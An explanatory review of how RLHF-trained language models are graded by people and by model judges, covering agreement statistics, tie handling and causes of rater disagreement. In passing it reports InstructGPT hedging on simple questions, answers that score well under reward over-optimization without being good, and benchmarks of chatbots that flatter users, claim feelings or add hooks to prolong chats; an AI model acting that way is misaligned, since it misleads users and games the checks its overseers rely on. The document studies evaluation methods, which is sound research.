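# Human evaluation and model-based grading of RLHF-trained language models: subjectivity, scalability and consistency

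## What is being graded, and how people and models grade it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it to turn a raw language model into an assistant that follows instructions. After training, someone has to check whether the model behaves as its developers intended. In human evaluation, people read the model's answers and score or compare them. In model-based grading, often called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), a second language model does this instead. Many researchers study how far model-based grading can replace human evaluation, which costs more, and others study whether human evaluation is as reliable as people assume.

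### How RLHF works, and why the result needs its own check

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sample answers that contractors wrote, and then went through three steps.

First, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Second, a reward model was trained on those comparisons to take a prompt x and an answer y and return a single number, r(x, y). For each pair, training lowers the quantity −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the function that turns log odds into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore estimates how likely a contractor is to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of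 0.8 means about 69%. Third, the language model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because too much optimization against the reward produces answers that score well without being good. Some newer methods train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

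None of this measures whether the finished model does what its developers wanted. The model was trained to satisfy a rough prediction of what about forty contractors preferred. The reward models picked the preferred answer about 72% of the time for contractors whose judgments they had been trained on and about 70% for other contractors, compared with 50% by chance. Ouyang and colleagues also changed the contractors' instructions between training and evaluation. They told contractors to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A high reward therefore could not show whether the model met the developers' final criteria.

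InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of an instruction to reward epistemic humility, which the reward model then learned. The reward model's scores could not have revealed the fault, because it scored hedged answers highly.

### What "behaves as intended" covers

Ouyang and colleagues used an existing framework in which a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Each quality was hard to measure. Honesty means that a model's statements match its beliefs, but they could not inspect those beliefs, so they instead measured truthfulness, which is whether the statements are true of the world. To measure harm, they first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as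 whether the answer denigrates a protected class. Judging helpfulness also involved guesswork, because the contractor had not written the prompt.

Developers have since written much longer accounts of what they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave and ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's root rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its goals can conflict. It also wants its models to avoid sycophancy and act as a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise".

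Grading a model against a specification of its behavior requires dividing the document into parts, and people divide it differently. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides OpenAI's specification into 197 testable tenets and Anthropic's into 205. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI divide the company's specification into 225 "focus areas", with 596 test prompts written for them.

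Some of these requirements have checkable answers. In one of Guo and Wolfe's tests, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and a user then asks for three. A grader can check the reply by counting the haiku. Deciding whether a comment on a nervous beginner's short story is kind or merely flattering takes judgment. Open-ended requests were also the larger share of the InstructGPT data, where writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering.

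Many requests mix the two. Suppose a parent types, "My son has a history project. When did the Berlin Wall come down?" One answer is just "9 November 1989." Another congratulates the son on his topic, gives the same date, describes the muddled press conference that sent crowds to the border crossings, offers to help with a timeline, and says the Wall had stood for 38 years. The correct figure is 28, since the Wall went up in August 1961. To decide which answer is better, a grader has to weigh the second answer's warmth and extra help against its factual error.

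### A human evaluation, from recruitment to result

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. This kind of screening selects for careful people, but also for people who agree with the researchers.

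Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took an expensive approach to choosing expert graders for *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations. They required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, use "expert" more loosely, for 58 people who were mostly graduate students. The same team also ran Chatbot Arena, a public website that didn't screen its voters. Visitors put their own question to two anonymous models, so they know what they meant by it, and vote for the better reply before learning the models' names.

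Raters then get written guidelines and a scoring format. The InstructGPT contractors scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice or made things up, and then ranked all the answers to a prompt, with ties encouraged. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts do blinded comparisons, ranking unlabelled pieces of work. The blinding was imperfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

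Raters also need time, since they make snap judgements when hurried. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed 20 graduate-level researchers as they compared answers. A comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one model. GDPval's comparisons took over an hour each.

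Last, if there is more than one vote, someone combines them. Patwardhan and colleagues had three experts grade each piece of work. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, to limit costs.

The preferred answer in the Berlin Wall pair depends on the instruction sheet. InstructGPT's training instructions put helpfulness first, so the warm answer probably wins under them. The final-evaluation instructions tell raters to normally rank the more truthful answer higher, unless the other answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. Two conscientious raters could disagree about whether the warm answer is *much* more helpful to a parent who asked for a date, or whether ten years is a *slight* error. They may also miss the error, because the year the Wall went up does not appear on the screen,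 and a rater who does not do the subtraction will see two correct answers, one of them friendlier. If three raters split two to one, the majority label looks the same as one from a unanimous panel.

### A model grading run

Much like a human grader, a model grader receives the item to be graded, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and it returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes grading one answer at a time, comparing two, and ranking a whole list. A grader's verdicts can differ between these formats. For example, it may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, but not prefer the first when it sees them side by side.

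Zheng and colleagues published their full prompts. In the one for comparisons, they instruct the grader to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", ignore the order and length of the answers, give a brief explanation, and then print a verdict for either answer or a tie. These instructions are hard to apply to the Berlin Wall pair, since the warm answer has more detail because it is longer.

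Graders often favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. An answer won only if it won both times, and a split counted as a tie. A tie on the Berlin Wall pair could mean that the grader found the answers equally good, or that it picked whichever came first both times.

A reference answer helps when there are facts to get right. On ten maths questions, each with the two candidate answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 with the default prompt accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 3 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had already worked out without seeing the candidates' answers, apparently because the candidates' mistakes had misled it before. But a reference only helps catch errors in what it covers. For example, "9 November 1989" is a good reference for the parent's question,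 but it would not reveal that "38 years" is wrong.

A rubric, a written list of criteria for one item, has the same limit. In a recent procedure by Guo and Wolfe, the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the *Model Spec*, the conversation and a short rubric that defines compliance for that case, then gives a score from 1 to 7 with a rationale. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 is a pass. If the rubric for the Berlin Wall question requires only the correct date, both candidates should pass. If it adds "and must contain no false claim about the Wall", the warm answer fails, provided the grader knows about 1961.

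Guo and Wolfe checked their rubrics against sample responses that people had labelled. When a rubric-based grade disagreed with the human label, they checked whether the rubric, the grader or the label was wrong. Compliance rates range from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or frequency. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which may be another reason for caution.

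Model graders come in several kinds. A prompted grader is a general-purpose model given instructions like the ones above, so changing its standard only requires rewriting the prompt. A fine-tuned grader has had extra training on verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one to compare work as their professional experts do, and offer it as a cheaper proxy, though they still recommend using the experts. A reward model returns only a score, without reasons, and can't be instructed to give accuracy more weight. For the Berlin Wall pair, it might return 1.1 for the curt answer and 1.9 for the warm one.

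Some recent graders also search documents or run code to gather evidence before deciding. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a grader confined to the text in front of it cannot settle a question that depends on facts outside that text. A grader with a search tool could look up when the Wall went up. On the benchmarks the survey compared, though, the gains from such methods were uneven.

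### Subjectivity, scalability, consistency, and validity besides

Subjectivity is the question of whose judgement counts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors, the customers who sent in prompts, and themselves, since they wrote the instructions. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. With a model grader, the judgements that count are those of whoever wrote the prompt and the rubric, and of the people whose preferences went into training the grader, who are harder to trace.

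Scalability is how many answers a method can grade with the time and money available. GDPval has 220 public tasks and uses nine expert verdicts on each, so testing one model takes 1,980 comparisons, each lasting over an hour. Guo and Wolfe's 596 prompts, with five readings each, require 2,980 verdicts, which a computer can produce whenever a new model appears.

A grader, human or model, is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same item again. Consistency is easy to confuse with agreement. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that existing evidence seldom shows whether a grader failed because its scoring was unstable or because it consistently disagreed with people.

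A method could do well on all of these and still lack validity, meaning that its verdicts don't track the quality they are supposed to track. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a perfectly repeatable grader to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. It proposes two measurements in place of one: how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and how often it changes after an edit that should. In the Berlin Wall case, changing "came down" to "fell" should not matter, but changing 28 to 38 should. A grader that always returns the same verdict gets full marks on the first measurement and zero on the second.

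Chen and colleagues tested seven model graders on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, using both harmless edits and edits that changed the correct verdict. When held to a similar level of stability, the graders kept their verdicts after about 94% of the harmless edits, but changed them after only 32% of the edits that should have changed them. Scientific overclaiming is subtle to grade, and the figures may not carry over to chat answers, but they show that a stable grader can still fail to change its verdict when it should.

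Sometimes grading errors come from the question the grader is asked. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which several AI agents worked together and a grader looked for false statements. The grader flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting another agent's mistake. Three capable graders made the same error when the researchers scored them in the same way, so a better model or a larger panel would not have helped.

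Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one human rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean supportive will choose the warm answer each time, and so will pass any test of whether their own choices are consistent.

### Why human verdicts are the usual yardstick, and why some researchers object

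Zheng and colleagues support model grading because it scales better than human evaluation, which they call "exceptionally slow and costly", and because a model grader gives reasons along with its score. They add that strong models, which are often trained with RLHF, already reflect human preferences to a considerable degree. A sceptic might worry about this, since the grader and the model it grades may have learned the same flaws. Li and colleagues add that a model can adapt its criteria to the task and that others can reproduce its results.

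The case for human graders is almost true by definition. If a model is meant to serve people, grading should measure what people think of its answers, and any other measure is a proxy. Zheng and colleagues are enthusiastic about GPT-4, but they still call human evaluation the gold standard for human preferences. In professional work, experts also weigh structure, style and relevance, which no answer key lists.

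That reasoning explains the choice of reference label, the verdict that researchers treat as correct when they test a grader. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), researchers typically validate a model grader by measuring how well it matches human judgements. *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, is an example. Three people labelled 997 responses under the same rubric as the model graders, the majority verdict became the "human consensus", and the graders were scored on how often they matched it. For matters of taste, it is hard to think of another reference label.

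Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that ratings always express a preference, since people asked for an opinion will often make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, so a grader can evidently agree with people fairly often without using the content of the answers.

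Feng and colleagues go furthest, proposing to test graders without human labels. Their method checks whether a verdict stays the same when the answers are reordered, and whether a grader's choices among six answers form a coherent ranking. This is a useful test of consistency, but a grader that declared every pair a tie would pass it perfectly. To show that their scores measure more than consistency, they report correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9 with two established benchmarks, at least one of which depends on human annotation. Chen and colleagues also rely on human annotators, in their case to decide which edits should change a verdict.

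The current dispute is more about who should supply human labels, and how carefully, than about whether to use them. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Perhaps GPT-4 had caught things they had missed, or perhaps it was just persuasive; the figures are consistent with both explanations. The Berlin Wall pair shows why this matters. If three hurried raters overlook the mistaken "38 years" and vote for the warm reply, their verdict becomes the reference label, and a model grader that spots the mistake and prefers the curt reply is marked wrong.

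## How often raters agree: people with people, people with models

When researchers test a model grader against human labels, it matters how often other people would have given the same labels. Agreement studies measure this by having several graders judge the same items separately and counting how often their verdicts match. These studies can compare two people, a model and a person, or two models.

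The usual argument for model grading is that if GPT-4 agrees with a person about as often as another person does, replacing that other person with GPT-4 seems to lose little. Whether this follows depends on how the researchers counted matches, which items they used, and which raters they compared.

### Correcting for luck

Two graders who toss a coin to pass or fail each answer will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

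kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave out passes and fails at random, but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two graders, A and B, each judge 200 answers. The table shows two ways they could reach the same raw agreement.

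| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 85 | 165 |
| Both fail | 85 | 5 |
| Only A passes | 15 | 15 |
| Only B passes | 15 | 15 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the balanced set, each grader passes half the answers. By chance, they would both pass an answer 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and both fail it another 25%, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. In the lopsided set, each grader passes 180 of the 200 answers. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

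A safety test can easily resemble the lopsided set if most of the answers are harmless. In that set, each grader failed 20 answers, but only 5 of those were the same. Their 85% agreement therefore gives little assurance that either grader can find the bad answers.

A kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is commonly called "moderate", and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". These terms are only a rough guide, because kappa depends on how often each label occurs as well as on the raters. Some studies instead use Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It can handle more than two raters, and with numerical scores it treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

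### People with people in early RLHF

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which preceded InstructGPT, OpenAI had people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. On one subset, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, excluding cases where a rater was indifferent. With two options and no ties, chance agreement is about 50%, so the researchers' 73% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.46, which is moderate agreement among the people who designed the task.

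Agreement depended a lot on the difficulty of the comparison. The researchers agreed on about 65% of comparisons when both summaries came from the same model, and on about 80% when one was written by a model and the other by a person. Discussing the comparisons raised their agreement to about 95%. The majority verdict of three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeller, but OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

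Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening evidently isn't necessary for this level of agreement.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, averaging about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and describes this as poor. If chance agreement was 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.26. Anthropic had chosen its workers for how well they wrote and conversed, without checking their labels against anyone else's, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It still trained on their choices, after discarding ties and the weakest preferences.

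Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. With separate judgments, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Presumably some of the disagreement over the overall preference was about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

People agreed with each other between 60% and 80% of the time in these projects. A model grader that agreed with people 75% of the time would therefore do about as well as the people who trained the first chat assistants.

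### What ties did to the MT-Bench result

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of agreement on MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. They concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, "the same level of agreement between humans". In their results for the first part of each question, GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but the rate exceeds 80% only when ties are excluded.

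| | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| Guessing at random | 33% | 50% |

The two columns cover different items. Of the 721 comparisons between two people, one column leaves out the 242 in which at least one person called a tie. Based on the rounded percentages, the two people agreed on only about 27% of those 242, by both calling a tie, so leaving them out removes the comparisons on which people agreed least.

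Excluding ties also raises the agreement expected by chance from a third to a half, but this explains only part of the increase. After correcting for chance, agreement is about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without them.

Dropping ties can also make an unreliable grader look better than it is. A verdict that flipped with the order of the answers counted as a tie, so a grader that was often inconsistent produced many ties. With ties counted, the first version of Claude agreed with public votes from Chatbot Arena on 53% of comparisons, against 64% for GPT-4. Without ties, the gap narrows to 84% against 87%, but those figures cover only 1,475 of Claude's 3,062 comparisons and 1,944 of GPT-4's 3,066. Claude's 84% therefore leaves out many comparisons in which it failed to pick a consistent winner.

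In the 2023 result, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did, roughly two times in three with ties and five in six without. Ties can reasonably be left out, since people use the tie button differently, and a developer who wants to know which of two models is better may not care how often they tie. But a real grading run includes close calls, and the grader has to give a verdict on them, so it is fairer to report both figures.

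Other researchers give partial agreement some credit. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data, gave two annotators one point for agreeing, half a point if only one of them called a tie, and zero otherwise. Their average score was 0.72. The same annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable at all. Agreement rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking how each paper scored ties.

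### Comparing a model with one person fairly

Even with ties settled, comparing GPT-4's 85% with people's 81% slightly favors GPT-4, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the human rate is one in three. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three people. A grader that always sided with the majority would beat the human rate on every split vote, even though two of the three people voted the same way it did.

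A better method is to set one person's rating aside, average the others, and check whether the model's rating or that person's is closer to the average.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support their users' agency. For the benchmark, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers, with about five ratings per answer. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score at an alpha of 0.583, while individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others at only 0.320. So o3 predicted the average crowdworker score considerably better than a typical crowdworker did.

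That advantage is real but limited, because a single hurried person's score contains a lot of noise. Averaging reduces that noise, so beating one crowdworker is easier than beating the average of five. When the researchers looked at cases where people and o3 disagreed, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time. But the researchers wrote the criteria that o3 was applying, so they were likely to find its judgments sensible.

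The design also has a small mismatch, since o3 was compared with the average of all the raters, while each person was compared with the average of the other raters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) avoids this by scoring the model grader and the left-out person against the same ratings, so any difference comes from who gave the rating. The annotators saw only the user's message and the model's reply, not which model had written it or how the grader had scored it. The researchers also sampled more heavily from responses late in training to get a wider spread of scores, which guards against the problem of a lopsided set, where nearly every response deserves the same verdict.

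### Can anyone tell the model from the people?

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model graders in a kind of Turing test. Three human annotators and 54 models graded the same 1,994 answers, each accompanied by a reference answer. They gave 1 for an answer that fully addressed the question, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for a failure. The annotators were experienced professionals who had completed a pilot of 350 tasks.

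To pass the first step of the test, a model's scores must reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 models passed. Correlation alone isn't enough, because a grader can rank answers well while marking all of them too harshly. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a grader that scores everything about 0.3 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

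The second step uses kappa. The three people had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other. For each model, the researchers take its average kappa with the people, subtract the human average, and divide by the spread among the human pairs:

z = (model's kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of human kappas

A model with z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and 23 models qualified. Han and colleagues call the four models that scored above 1 "super-consistent", but leave open whether those scores reflect greater reliability or oversimplification of hard cases.

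The test is clever, but a reader might fairly object to relying on its categories, because the spread comes from just three pairs of human raters.

The test estimates a standard deviation from only three numbers, and it is easier to pass when the people disagree more. The differences are also small. The top model, Mixtral 8x22B, had a kappa of 0.813, only 0.012 above the human figure. When Han and colleagues widened the "human-like" band from 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, all four super-consistent models moved into it.

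These kappas are high for people and models alike, probably because every grader had a reference answer to check against. On less clearly defined questions, agreement among people and agreement between people and models tend to fall together. *Athena* (2024), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks, had GPT-4-Turbo and three people grade the same agent's behaviour. On safety, kappa was 0.74 between the model and people and 0.76 among people. On helpfulness, the figures were 0.38 and 0.44, and the researchers attributed this lower agreement to the annotators having no shared definition of helpfulness.

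Models often agree with experts slightly less than people do. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues' trained grader agreed with professional experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), human annotators matched domain experts' verdicts about 70% of the time and AI annotators about 64%.

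Some studies accept scores that are close rather than identical. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, had GPT-4.1 rate from 1 to 5 how far an answer endorsed restricting a right. Two people also rated 100 of the answers. The two people gave the same score 56% of the time and came within one point of each other 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. GPT-4.1 differed from either person by two points or more on only 4 answers, which Samway and colleagues took as grounds for confidence. But on a five-point scale, a grader that gave every answer a 3 would be within one point whenever a person gave a 2, 3 or 4.

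### When the average hides a weak spot

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *EUDAIMONIA* what a single overall figure can conceal. Their benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether a reply breaks a given rule.

In the first validation study, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. Pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Claude agreed with people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, which by the usual standard makes it nearly as good a rater as a person.

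Some of the nine rules had few examples among those 90 replies, so the researchers ran a second study with 20 replies for each rule. People agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. Claude agreed with them 82.2% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.4% and GPT-5.4 71.7%. The gap had widened, and it was much larger on some rules than on others:

| Rule | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
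|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invented personal life | 95% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| No flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| No hooks to prolong the chat | 95% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |

Each row covers only 20 replies, so two different verdicts would shift the human figures by ten points. Even so, all three models fall well short of people on flattery, where the grader has to decide whether praise is more than the user's message deserves. Flattery is one of the more important things to grade correctly in a model trained on human approval, and a developer who had read only the first study would not have known about this weakness in model graders.

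Claude's lead over the other two may be partly because the researchers revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading. Another model may apply the same wording differently. The choice of grader had little effect on which chatbots ranked highest, even though pairs of graders agreed on only 74% to 86% of verdicts. Conversely, high agreement on individual verdicts does not guarantee a correct ranking.

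### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these studies sets a threshold for when a model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) try to set one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They argue that kappa measures agreement within a group rather than how the model compares with the group, and that majority labels erase individual views. Their test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

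Suppose that for the test, Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same 100 answers as pass or fail, and so does a model.

1. Leave Ana out. Ben and Chloe's labels are now the reference.
2. For each answer, check whether the model or Ana agrees better with Ben and Chloe. If they do equally well, both get credit.
3. Add up the credit. Say the model does at least as well as Ana on 86 answers, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 88.
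4. Subtract an allowance from Ana's figure, because the model is cheaper and faster. With an allowance of 15 points, the model has to beat 73%.
5. Use a statistical test to check that the model's 86% clears this bar by more than luck would explain, given only 100 answers.
6. Repeat the process with Ben left out, then Chloe, correcting for the fact that three tests offer three chances of a lucky result.
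7. The model passes if it clears the bar against at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

Averaging the model's figure from step 3 over all three people gives what Calderon and colleagues call the average advantage probability. This is the chance that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator, and is useful for comparing model graders.

The allowance is the most debatable part, because it lets a model pass while being somewhat worse than every person it replaces. Calderon and colleagues argue that if experts are expensive, a slightly worse grader may still be the better choice. That seems reasonable for labelling a large dataset. It is harder to accept for a safety check, where the few answers the model gets wrong could be the ones that matter. A researcher can set a smaller allowance for such a check.

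They tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and technique passed. This shows that a suitable model grader often exists, but because they tried so many combinations, it is weaker evidence that any particular one will do. Researchers still have to run the test on their own task.

### Easy items and shared mistakes

A high agreement rate may mean only that the items were easy. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A grader that agrees with people on 97% of easy pairs and 70% of close ones would have an overall agreement rate of about 92% if four-fifths of the test pairs were easy, but about 75% if only one-fifth were.

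This matters because developers often need a grader for close comparisons. A team choosing between two late versions of the same model is comparing similar answers, and on such answers OpenAI's own researchers agreed only 65% of the time. A validation study that compares a strong model with a weak one will overstate how well the grader handles close comparisons.

Choosing only items on which people agree is therefore a poor way to improve a test, and it can be a poor way to train a reward model too. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on sets of 2,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons, with a different level of agreement in each set. Agreement on individual pairs ranged from an even split among 22 people to a unanimous choice by 22. The set with the least agreement produced the worst model, but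 a set with a range of agreement produced a more accurate model than the set with the most agreement.

Graders can also agree because they make the same mistake. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Two such workers would agree, and a model grader that couldn't open the links might well agree with both. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because it removes only the agreement expected by chance.

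Huang and colleagues' results on flattery suggest that model graders can share a standard that people don't. The three graders had kappas of 0.68 to 0.82 with each other on that rule across the full benchmark, but 0.33 to 0.44 with people in the smaller validation study. Checking Claude's verdicts on flattery against Gemini's would not have revealed this weaker agreement with people.

The Alternative Annotator Test has the same limitation, since a model loses credit whenever it detects a mistake that all the annotators missed, as could happen with the Berlin Wall pair.

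## What disagreement between people means

An agreement rate counts every mismatch between two raters the same way, whether one of them made a mistake or both were careful but want different things from a chatbot. Telling these cases apart requires each rater's own verdict, but datasets often release only a majority or an average. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect real differences in interpretation rather than bad annotation, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends that view from ordinary annotators to experts.

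### Where raters split

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Both consist mostly of real users' requests, each with two candidate answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the one they preferred was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two scores showed which answer they preferred. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the items with the most disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues put them back.

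A pair counts as split if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Raters split on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes opposite strong preferences more than near misses, was 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

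A panel can split even when most people agree. If one person in ten would dissent on every pair, a panel of four would still split on about a third of them. Readers therefore can't tell from the rates alone whether the dissenters were careless or had good reason to disagree. To find out why people disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 split pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes, often more than one for the same split.

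| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
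| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors contributed to a minority of disagreements, while factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts contributed to over 75%. The mix of causes depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes some from a dataset that Anthropic built to test harmlessness, which probably explains why its raters disagreed about refusals and HelpSteer2's rarely did. Assigning causes also takes judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled a new sample, their kappa was just under 0.6.

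### Matching the remedy to the cause

For someone running an evaluation, the useful question about a split is what would fix it.

If raters disagree because some of them made a mistake, more votes usually help. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of spotting the better answer. A majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. But this works only if raters are right more often than not. In the Berlin Wall pair, perhaps only 40% of raters would do the subtraction and notice that "38 years" is wrong. A panel of nine would then reach the right verdict just 27% of the time, less often than a single rater, so an error that most people miss calls for a fact-check.

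Adding more graders doesn't resolve the ambiguity in a vague prompt. One HelpSteer2 user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). In one answer, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it printed a database command prompt and waited for input. A larger panel would show which interpretation is more popular, but a clearer prompt would establish which one the user meant. But real users write vague prompts, so a developer may want to keep some in the test and tell graders whether the model should guess, cover several interpretations or ask for clarification.

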